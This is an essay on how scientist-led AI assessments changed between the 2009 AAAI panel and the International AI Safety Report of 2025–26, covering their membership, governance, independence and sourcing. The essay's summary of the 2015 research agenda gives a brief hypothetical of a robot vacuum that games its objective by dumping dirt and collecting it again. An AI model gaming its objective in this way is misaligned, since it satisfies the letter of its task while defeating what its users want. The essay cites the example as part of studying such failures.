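# How scientist-led assessments of AI changed between the 2009 AAAI panel and the International AI Safety Report

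## The panels, principles and reports being compared

Since 2009, groups of scientists have tried several times to tell the public and governments what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it might cause. The first was a panel of 25 researchers, most of whom met over a weekend in California. Its chairs then wrote up the findings in a few pages. Scientists later produced a research agenda, a list of 23 principles, and two reports from a Stanford University study that its organisers plan to continue for at least a century. The most recent effort is the International AI Safety Report, a series that the UK government commissioned at an international summit in 2023. Its 2026 edition has over 100 contributors, including people nominated by 29 governments.

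Most of these documents are panel reports, consensus statements or evidence syntheses. A panel report gives the shared judgement of experts whom a convenor invited to discuss a question, as happened in 2009. A consensus statement, such as the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, is a short text that lists only what a set share of the participants or signatories accept. An evidence synthesis, such as the International AI Safety Report, gathers published research on a question and sets out, with references, what that research supports. The people overlap more than the methods do. For example, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich sat on the 2009 panel and later became a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

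### The 2009 panel and its model from 1975

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society for the field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence, and the social, legal and ethical problems that might follow. It also asked the panel to respond to the worry that people could lose control of such machines, and to suggest what researchers could do in advance, such as setting guidelines for research or policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave.

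AAAI set up the panel partly because of public anxiety. It pointed to films about machines that escape control and to two older ideas. One was the statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which computers start designing computers more intelligent than themselves. The other was the "singularity" of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

The panelists worked in three subgroups, talked by email and phone for several months, and then met on February 21–22, 2009, at Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California. AAAI names 19 of the 25 in its photograph of the attendees. In August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised each subgroup's discussions in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They called this an interim report and noted that the final one had not yet appeared. AAAI's page on the panel still links to no later report, only to the chairs' summary, slides from a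 conference briefing and a newspaper article, so outsiders know the panel's conclusions largely through its two chairs.

One subgroup seems to have changed its subject. AAAI lists it as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the chairs describe a group on shorter-term challenges: privacy, smoother handovers between automated systems and people, and the chance that criminals or hostile governments would use AI. Another subgroup discussed the pace and control of AI, and the panelists were mostly sceptical of radical outcomes. The third covered law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system makes a damaging and unforeseen decision.

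Horvitz and Selman admitted that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, but they also wanted the symbolism. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. Biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material, the field was moving quickly, and a moratorium on the research was also recent.

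The AI chairs took from that meeting the general aim that scientists should take responsibility for the social effects of their work. They also took its report as a model, hoping for an assessment, with recommendations, that was as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975 and as suitable for both scientists and the public. They thought the two cases were otherwise different, because the biologists had needed to act urgently, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. The chairs did see real-world applications arriving faster, and sophisticated methods reaching developers well outside the research community. Still, some panelists thought the sense of urgency was mostly among non-experts, and the chairs gave as examples a book and a forthcoming film titled "The Singularity is Near".

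The AI panel had no moratorium to decide on, which is probably why its chairs mainly produced a list of topics that deserved more research and attention.

### A research agenda and a list of principles

The next effort began in 2015 at "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on making AI robust and beneficial. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used input from the attendees to write *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. They asked what research would help society benefit from AI while avoiding the pitfalls. They described their work as a natural continuation of the AAAI panel and similar projects, and quoted the panel's recommendation that researchers define "intelligence explosion" more carefully.

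Their answer is a set of examples, which they say nobody should read as exhaustive. The short-term part covers labour markets, law, ethics and computer science. Within computer science they separate four ways in which a system can go wrong:

- Verification concerns whether the builders met the formal requirements.
- Validity concerns whether those requirements were the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner whose instructions are to pick up as much dirt as possible could satisfy them by dumping its dirt and collecting it again, over and over.
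- Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

The long-term part goes through the same four problems again for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

This document does not fully fit any of the three descriptions. Three authors wrote the article, a conference advised them, and an open letter based on it collected over 8,000 signatures. The letter is close to a consensus statement, but its signatories endorsed a programme of research, so their signatures are weak evidence that they agreed on how likely the dangers are. Russell and colleagues also reported that researchers differ widely on the chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks.

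The Future of Life Institute held a second conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which took part, described it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting and said AI leaders came to discuss "steps we can take to ensure that the technology is beneficial" (CSER, 2017). According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it ran from January 5 to 8 and drew more than 100 people, including researchers in economics, law, ethics and philosophy.

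The result was the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements in three groups, which the organisers published as an open letter. The same wiki reports 1,797 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab counts the principles among the earliest and most influential sets of rules for governing AI. The first principle, reproduced in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019), is that the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The second is that investments in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Principles like these concern what people ought to do and give little information about what AI systems could do in January 2017.

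### The One Hundred Year Study

The 2009 panel also led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which started in autumn 2014 and is based at Stanford University. Its Standing Committee, of which Horvitz was an early member, modeled the study on the AAAI panel but made it recurring, appointing a new Study Panel every five years to assess the state of the field.

The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), came out in September 2016. Its preface describes the 2009 Asilomar meeting as three days long, while AAAI lists only two dates. After considering options such as a survey of subfields or a close look at one technology, the committee chose to ask how AI is likely to influence a typical North American city by 2030. Seventeen panelists led by Peter Stone, a member of the 2009 panel, answered this narrow question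 for eight areas of life, from transportation and healthcare to employment and entertainment. Because it focused on cities, the report did not cover military uses. The panelists' policy recommendations included more technical expertise in government and more money for research on fairness, security and privacy.

The next panel, chaired by Michael Littman, also had 17 members and published AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. The committee had widened the question from North American cities to people and societies worldwide. It had also funded two preparatory workshops, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One examined AI predictions about human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other looked at the use of AI in caring for people.

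The committee wanted later panels to be able to measure change, and it credits Horvitz with the reasoning that a line needs at least two points. It therefore suggested standing questions that each new panel could answer afresh. The 2021 report has 12 of these questions, two more from the workshops, and notes on what had and had not changed since 2016. Invited panels wrote both reports, with far more time and room than the 2009 panelists had.

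### Bletchley Park and the International AI Safety Report

Governments became involved at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park on November 1–2, 2023. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK government. On the opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. It also commits the signatories to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

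The mandate for a report followed on November 2 and is set out in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). The report was to summarise the best existing research, produce no new material, and identify where more research was needed. Unlike the Stanford panels, it was to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Representatives of the participating countries would advise, the United Kingdom would supply the secretariat, and the report would appear before the next summit. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, as chair.

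The precedent had also changed. The chairs of the 2009 panel had looked to a single meeting of biologists. In a speech on the same day, which the UK government published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak traced the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments obtain regular reviews of climate research. Bengio also names the IPCC as the inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

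An interim report, usually counted as having 75 contributors, came out in May 2024, in time for the summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed on January 29, 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Its 96 contributors had worked on the interim text's scientific rigour, added topics such as openly released models, and reorganized the material for policymakers. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, such as those on jobs or privacy, and does not try to weigh AI's benefits in full.

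General-purpose AI, the subject of the International AI Safety Report, is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio's example of a recent advance is OpenAI's o3 model, whose early results were strong in programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. In 2016, Stone and colleagues found no sign that a "general purpose" AI existed; each application still took years of specialised work. The 2009 and 2016 panels could therefore treat general-purpose AI as a prospect at most.

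Two shorter reports, called Key Updates, came between the full editions because the field moves too fast for a yearly publication. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*, covers new capabilities and their implications for several risks. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) dates it to October 15, 2025. The second, also from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reviews research on managing risks, and the same government's *Second key update* (2025) dates it to November 25.

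The second full edition appeared on February 3, 2026 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). It had over 100 contributors (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

| Year | Work | Convenor | Contributors | Type of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | AAAI panel | AAAI president | 25 | Invited panel |
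| 2015 | Research priorities | Future of Life Institute (conference) | 3 authors | Research agenda with open letter |
| 2016 | AI100, first report | AI100 Standing Committee | 17 | Invited panel |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | Over 100 attendees | Consensus statement |
| 2021 | AI100, second report | AI100 Standing Committee | 17 | Invited panel |
| 2024 | International AI Safety Report, interim | UK government, after Bletchley | 75 | Evidence synthesis |
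| 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first edition | UK government, after Bletchley | 96 | Evidence synthesis |
| 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | UK government, after Bletchley | Over 100 | Evidence synthesis |

The contributor counts are only roughly comparable. The 25 people counted for 2009 were all panel members, including the two chairs. The January 2025 count is 96, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) rounds up to 100. About two thirds of the 96 were advisers: 32 senior advisers and the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who were nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The other 31 were the chair, the scientific lead, the lead writer and the writing group.

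## Who took part and who had the last word

Eric Horvitz convened the 2009 panel, and he and his co-chair, Bart Selman, also wrote the main account of its conclusions. They therefore had a large say in who took part and in what outsiders could read about the discussion. In later efforts, different people usually did the convening and the writing, and by 2024 there were written rules on who decided what.

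### Panels chosen from inside the field

Horvitz and Selman described the panelists as leading AI researchers, well known for their contributions to theory and practice, and gave no other selection criteria. A short history in AI100's 2021 report adds that scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law took part. Both descriptions are probably fair, since the panelists came from within AI research or close to it and some also worked on these other subjects. Margaret Boden worked on philosophy and cognitive science as well as AI, and Edwina Rissland studied legal reasoning by computer.

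AAAI lists a chair for each of the three subgroups: David McAllester for pace and control, Milind Tambe for disruptive advances, and David Waltz for ethics and law. All three were AI researchers. Waltz's subgroup discussed the value of involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, so its members apparently knew they lacked those experts.

The chairs' account mentions no vote or sign-off by the 25 members. A few members presented the work in public in July 2009, when Horvitz and Selman moderated a session at a large AI conference in Pasadena and six panelists gave highlights of the deliberations. The panelists included Tambe, Waltz and Thomas Dietterich (IJCAI, 2009). Their audience was again mostly AI researchers.

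How the panel was chosen probably affected its conclusions. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He wrote that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and that the panelists found them too alarmist. Horvitz had drawn the members from AI, so the people who took those warnings most seriously were mostly not there to argue for them. The panelists may well have been right about the technology of 2009, but their scepticism is better evidence of what established AI researchers thought than of how likely the feared outcomes were.

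Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, separated the people who choose a panel from the people who write its report. He proposed a Standing Committee with rotating membership that would recruit each Study Panel and could set the panel's terms of reference. Each panel would work for about a year. He put the study at a university because he thought a university would be the most stable host for something meant to last a century.

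The first Standing Committee expected to have several years to recruit its Study Panel. Public interest in AI grew so quickly that the committee shortened the schedule within months, according to Grosz and Stone (2018) in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*. Barbara Grosz, the committee's first chair, and Stone had both been members of the 2009 panel. The committee recruited Stone to chair the Study Panel, then worked with him to choose AI experts from universities and companies, along with scholars of law, political science, policy and economics who already knew AI well. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush left the panel less diverse in geography and field than they had wanted, and that some readers noticed.

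The committee tried to correct this for the second report. It recruited new committee members with expertise in ethics and the social sciences, and it funded the two preparatory workshops in response to feedback on the first report. Michael Littman, whom the committee had invited to chair the panel, estimated in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) that around half the panel's members had expertise in social issues rather than a technical background in computer science. They included the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the sociologist Karen Levy and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The panel was still geographically narrow. Only five of the 17 members listed an institution outside the United States, in Britain, Canada, Japan or Australia, and none listed one in Africa or Latin America.

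The panelists wrote both Stanford reports, and no government had to approve them. The Standing Committee had some influence on the text, though. In 2021 the panelists thanked it for detailed comments on everything from tone to word choices, and they credited Stone, by then the committee's chair, with finding ways to negotiate their differences of opinion. Companies had influence too, because the panel that wrote the AI100 report included employees of Google, LinkedIn and Sony AI.

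### Votes among invited guests

The Future of Life Institute chose the participants for its 2017 conference and then gave them a vote. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* describes such conferences as "invite-only". The guests were not all AI researchers. Participant biographies from the Future of Life Institute (2017) include Erik Brynjolfsson, who directed a research initiative at MIT, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for worrying about AI that surpasses people. Outsiders' warnings had reached the 2009 panel only in writing or through films, whereas Bostrom, one of the best-known people giving such warnings, attended in 2017.

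The organisers drafted the principles in several rounds, which they describe in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it into a set of principles. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of a single principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

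The participants decided which principles stayed, while the organisers wrote the first draft and had already chosen who could vote. Because the voters had all accepted an invitation to a conference on beneficial AI, reaching the 90% threshold does not imply similar support among AI researchers in general.

Invited meetings have continued alongside the government-backed reports. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and other specialists met in Singapore, and in May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were among the organisers. The Singapore Consensus takes the January 2025 International AI Safety Report as its starting point and sets out priorities for research on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It is a similar kind of document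 to the 2015 research agenda, which Russell and Tegmark also helped to write. An invited meeting can suit setting research priorities reasonably well, since its organisers mainly need people who know which problems are open. It is a weaker way to tell governments how large a risk is, because the answer could depend a lot on who is invited.

### The written rules of 2024

The rules for the International AI Safety Report date from February 1, 2024, a few months before the interim edition. They appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures that divides the work among five parties.

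The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and makes the final decision on its scope, who is in the writing group, and its content, including the final wording. The Expert Advisory Panel advises on all three, but the Chair does not have to follow its advice.

The Chair also appoints the writers, who should come from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise, and a group of senior advisers, who give the writers direction, advice and support. The government publishes the names of both groups, and their members share credit for the report. In 2009, Dietterich was one of 25 people who produced a shared judgement. He had a quite different role as a senior adviser to both full editions, because senior advisers comment on a text that other people write and the Chair has the final say on.

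Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each nation present at Bletchley Park nominates one member, as does the United Nations. The OECD also has a nominee, whom the rules do not mention and who seems to have been added later. The Chair presides over the panel, which meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and comments on drafts. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring members to consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in the report.

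For the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil, Chile, China and India nominated academics to the Expert Advisory Panel. Canada and the United Kingdom nominated government science advisers, and others, including Kenya, Singapore and the United States, nominated officials from ministries or agencies. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who had also been a member of the 2021 Stanford panel. The Expert Advisory Panel therefore includes both independent scientists and people whose job is to represent a government, and the same rules apply to comments from both.

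The fifth party is the Secretariat. It recruits writers and advises the Chair on whom to choose. It also convenes the Expert Advisory Panel, collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises on how to make the report suit a policy audience. For the January 2025 edition, eight of its ten named members worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and two at Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio is based. For the 2026 edition, nine came from the UK body, by then called the AI Security Institute, and five from Mila.

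The 2024 rules give the last word to the Chair, Bengio, alone, but in the January 2025 edition the contributors wrote that the experts writing the report "collectively had full discretion over its content" under his leadership. The two statements are consistent if Bengio rarely overruled the writers, which seems likely, but he held the formal authority.

The rules applied only to the interim report and the first full edition, and called for a review before any further editions. The 2026 edition has much the same structure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again give the writing team full discretion under the Chair and state that the Expert Advisory Panel provided only technical feedback. They also added layers within the writing team of more than 30 people, with two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers.

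### Reviewers from companies and civil society

The 2024 rules do not mention outside reviewers, but both full editions used them. For the 2026 edition, specialists on each subject read early drafts, and then the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers acted on comments where they thought it appropriate, so no reviewer could insist on a change.

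The January 2025 edition lists 14 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu, but not OpenAI. The 2026 edition lists 18, including OpenAI. Zhipu is no longer listed, so no Chinese developer is among the industry reviewers, although China still had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. The civil society list grew from 19 organisations to about 30, with additions such as the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia.

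These labels are somewhat loose. The civil society list for 2026 includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Some reviewing organisations also employed contributors. SaferAI, for example, reviewed the 2026 edition and employed Malcolm Murray, one of the edition's three chapter leads. Such reviews can catch errors and omissions, but they aren't fully independent of the report's contributors.

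Companies helped write the Stanford reports but only commented on the International AI Safety Report. Neither edition's writing group includes anyone listed as an employee of a leading AI developer. Developers know things about their own systems that others can't easily find out, which is a good reason to let them comment, but they also have an obvious interest in how the report describes the risks of those systems.

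### How independent the report is

The UK government commissioned the report, chose its Chair, supplies most of the Secretariat and owns the copyright. Companies whose products the report assesses also read it before publication. Readers may reasonably ask whether the text is independent of the government and these companies.

The main protection against government interference is that the Chair controls the wording. In his foreword to the January 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that the UK government had agreed the scientists should have "complete independence", and that this was important to him. The report also makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments less reason to interfere, because a ministry has less to lose from a sentence about the evidence on cyberattacks than from one calling for a new law.

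These protections guard against open interference better than quiet influence. The Secretariat can shape the text by suggesting writers, summarising nominees' comments, and advising on what policymakers will understand. That does not mean it has done so improperly, but outsiders have no good way to check, because the rules do not require the Secretariat to publish the comments of nominees or companies, or the writers' replies. The IPCC publishes review comments and its authors' responses. A similar record would let readers see whether a company had asked for a passage to be softened and whether the writers had agreed.

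Disclosure of interests is the other weak point. One of the 2024 principles is that reports should be transparent about contributors' interests, but the procedures do not specify how to do this. They include no declaration form, no list of interests that count, and no requirement for anyone to step aside. The contributor lists in both editions give affiliations, and the January 2025 list includes a note that two senior advisers contributed before taking jobs at companies, one of them at Meta. This information is useful, but affiliations do not show research grants, consulting fees or shares.

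The safeguards against a government or company dictating the text look fairly strong on paper, but protection against subtler influence depends mostly on trust in Bengio and his writers.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC gives governments much more power over the final text. Scientists write its assessments, but government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists take part in the approval sessions to keep the summary consistent with the full assessment.

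Government approval has a large advantage, because a government that has accepted every sentence will find it hard to dismiss the findings later. But approval takes time, and a few determined governments may water down a sentence that most scientists support. Bengio's report does not need government approval, so no government can block a sentence. Governments have not accepted its wording either, and both editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

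AI changes quickly, which is probably the best argument for doing without approval. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) faced the same problem when designing a different body in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They kept approval, but noted that a one-year cycle of writing and approval is much faster than the IPCC's. They proposed that a council of 40 member states approve each annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Changing the experts' wording would also require a two-thirds majority, but any single state could add a footnote of dissent.

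### The United States drops off the list

The United States nominated Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce for the first full edition. The 29 countries named in the 2026 edition do not include the United States. The change is easy to miss because the 2026 edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a figure that includes the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

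The UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated on July 4, 2025, still has an American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration had been in office for more than five months by then, so it did not leave the panel as soon as it took office. It had already made its attitude to AI safety fairly clear. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts that Vice President JD Vance told leaders at the Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. A month later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them.

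According to Bengio, the United States gave feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. The refusal is unsurprising given the US shift away from AI safety, but it is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text or wanted less to do with international agreements. I lean weakly towards the second explanation, since the United States was also leaving other international bodies around that time.

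The report was also independent enough to come out even though the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, withheld its name. Under a consensus rule, American delegates could have held up the summary until they got changes or abandoned the process. But without their country's name on the report, policymakers in Washington can more easily treat it as other people's work.

### The United Nations panel

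The United Nations now has its own assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It is the only effort described here that found its members through an open call. Capital FM's *UN chief submits list of individuals for AI scientific panel* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General submitted 40 names to the General Assembly on February 4, 2026. More than 2,600 people had applied. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The General Assembly then appointed all 40 for three years. They serve in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government, company or institution.

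Governments vote on who sits on the UN panel, while at the IPCC they vote on the text of the summary. For the International AI Safety Report they do neither. Each government picks one adviser, and the Chair picks the writers. Appointment by the General Assembly may give the UN panel more legitimacy in countries that were not represented at Bletchley Park, but it also makes selection more political. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He says institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority.

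The panel first met in March 2026 and had only a few months to set its working methods and produce an assessment. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) dates the assessment to July 1, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The assessment covers seven areas, including economics, human rights, culture and child safety as well as security, so it is much broader than Bengio's report. A fuller version should follow in 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

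Disclosure has already become a problem here too. The March 2025 draft of the panel's rules would have required experts to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Morse and colleagues wanted to go further by keeping anyone with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee. In September 2026, Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation, and a link to a company's donor is less direct than payment by the company, but a list of affiliations would miss such a link.

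The UN panel is also connected to the International AI Safety Report, though their rules differ. Bengio, who led the report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In 2026 he and his colleagues narrowed the report, partly to complement the panel's work. Both tell governments that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Given Bengio's role in both, this agreement should probably not be counted as two independent groups of scientists reaching the same conclusion.

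## Which sources were used and how they were cited

Horvitz and Selman name few sources in their 2009 interim report, which has no notes, citations or reference list. This makes the evidence hard to check for readers who distrust the people behind the report. For example, Horvitz and Selman mention that panelists reviewed "prior writings" on the idea of an intelligence explosion, but not which ones.

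This gap is serious because it affects the panel's main conclusion. The subgroup on pace and control wanted researchers to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. But the chairs themselves offer little explanation beyond a remark about AI's disappointing pace. Readers learn that a group of leading researchers was sceptical, but not whether they had found a flaw in I. J. Good's argument or just thought such machines were a long way off.

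The chairs also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used advances in AI for malevolent purposes. They may well have been right, but they don't say who had looked for such uses or where. A final report might have included references.

### Citations between 2015 and 2021

Russell and colleagues wrote more like academics. The short-term half of their research agenda alone has 50 numbered references, the first to the 2009 panel. Many are to work that others could continue, such as a project that mathematically checked a complete operating-system kernel against its specification.

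Some of their broader claims have no reference, though, including that there was "a broad consensus" that AI research was progressing steadily and that researchers differed widely on the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks. To argue against dismissing that chance, they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and the astronomer Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. These cases show that eminent scientists can be wrong about what is possible, but a survey of AI researchers would have been better evidence of what the field thought in 2015.

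The Asilomar principles of 2017 have no references. Most don't need any, because they say what researchers ought to do, which no paper can prove. But one principle rests on a factual claim, that there is no consensus about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities, and readers have to take that claim on trust.

The Stanford reports of 2016 and 2021 are closer to ordinary scholarship, with notes that let readers look up individual claims. But the panelists used their judgement to answer a committee's questions and did not set out to survey the literature.

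### Six signs of a good source

The UK government's 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report require the writers to be transparent about their sources, cite only high-quality ones, and acknowledge the limitations of the evidence where relevant. Because the field moves quickly, the rules also allow some sources that have not been peer reviewed.

The rules do not define "high-quality". Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition, supplied six criteria. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has the same six but calls them indicators:

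- an original contribution that advances the field
- thorough engagement with existing research, accurately interpreted
- discussion of possible objections in good faith
- a clear description of the methods, with critical discussion of why the researchers chose them
- a clear account of the methods' limitations
- influence in the scientific community

Neither edition specifies how many of the six quality indicators a source needs to meet. A reader with some expertise can check most of them by reading the paper. Influence is harder to justify as a sign of quality, because a flawed paper can be very influential and a good new paper has had no time to influence anyone. Applying this indicator strictly would have excluded much of the newest research, so the writers presumably treated the list as a guide.

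The indicators also suit research papers better than some of the other sources cited. For example, the interim list includes Anthropic's announcement of a partnership with Google Cloud. The announcement is good evidence that the partnership exists, but it has no methods to describe or objections to discuss.

The duty to acknowledge limitations had a more visible effect. For the January 2025 edition, the contributors added passages on gaps in the evidence. The privacy passage, for example, notes that nobody knows how much personal data is used to train general-purpose AI, or how likely models are to memorise and expose it.

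### Why preprints and company reports got in

Much of the unreviewed work consists of preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review or without it. By the time a study of a particular AI model has passed review, the model may be out of date. The January 2025 edition covers evidence published before December 5, 2024. Its writers counted o1, which OpenAI had released only that September, among the most powerful models of the time. The studies of o1 that they cite include a preprint that R. Thomas McCoy and four co-authors posted in October. If the writers had insisted on peer review, they would have had little on o1 apart from OpenAI's own account.

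The International AI Safety Report also draws on companies' own accounts, because the developer is sometimes the only source. For his note on o3, Bengio had to rely on early test results from OpenAI, which had not yet released the model, and he warned that there was no public information about how it performed in the real world. The 2026 edition cites companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyber operations. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

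The drawback is that companies choose what to publish. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report calls this an information gap and notes that companies often share little about a model before its wide release because of commercial and safety concerns. A developer could publish only accurate results and still mislead readers by leaving out the tests that went badly.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also uses forecasts as sources, so its sources now include people's expectations as well as findings about existing systems. Bengio explains in his foreword that the report draws on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios. Because other organisations did the forecasting, the writers arguably kept to their mandate to produce no new material.

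### What the asterisk means

The International AI Safety Report marks many of its company sources with an asterisk. In the interim list, Bengio defines a starred reference as either a publication by an AI company or a preprint with at least half its authors affiliated with one. The January 2025 definition is limited to for-profit AI companies and comes with a caution that the classification relies only on the affiliations printed in each publication and is not exhaustive.

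The star appears in the text as well as in the list, so readers see it next to the claim. For instance, the January 2025 edition cites an article on the growing use of general-purpose AI in healthcare, and the reference has a star because the article is by the consulting firm McKinsey. A star means that the people who produced the source may have had a commercial interest in it. It does not mean that the source is wrong or that the report's writers thought less of it.

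A reference without a star may still come entirely from a company. Apart from work that a company publishes itself, the definition covers only preprints, so papers by company employees get no star if they appear in a journal or at a conference. For example, the interim list has no star on the 2020 paper in which OpenAI's researchers introduced the language model GPT-3, because it appeared in the proceedings of a major conference. The reason for this rule is probably that reviewers have already checked such papers. But peer review does not remove a commercial interest, and a reader who uses the stars to work out how much of the evidence comes from industry will underestimate it.

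The writers also seem to have used the star a little inconsistently. In the January 2025 list, it marks a document by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit. McCoy and the same four co-authors wrote two papers on that list about the weaknesses of language models. The 2023 paper has a star, but the one about o1 does not. A change of jobs could explain this, but the stars are best treated as a rough guide.

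### How many references, and of what kind

The interim report has 861 numbered references and the January 2025 edition has 1,366, an increase of 59% in about eight months. The second figure includes one duplicate, a preprint on the security of NVIDIA's chips.

A hand count of 86 entries from each list gives some idea of what the references cover. The writers numbered the references roughly in the order they cited them, so each block comes from one part of the text. Entries 41 to 126 of the interim list mainly concern capabilities, including robotics, computing power, tests of language models and the returns from making models larger. The last 86 entries of the January 2025 list mainly concern ways to monitor AI systems and protect privacy.

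| | Interim report, entries 41–126 | January 2025 edition, entries 1281–1366 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Capabilities | Monitoring and privacy |
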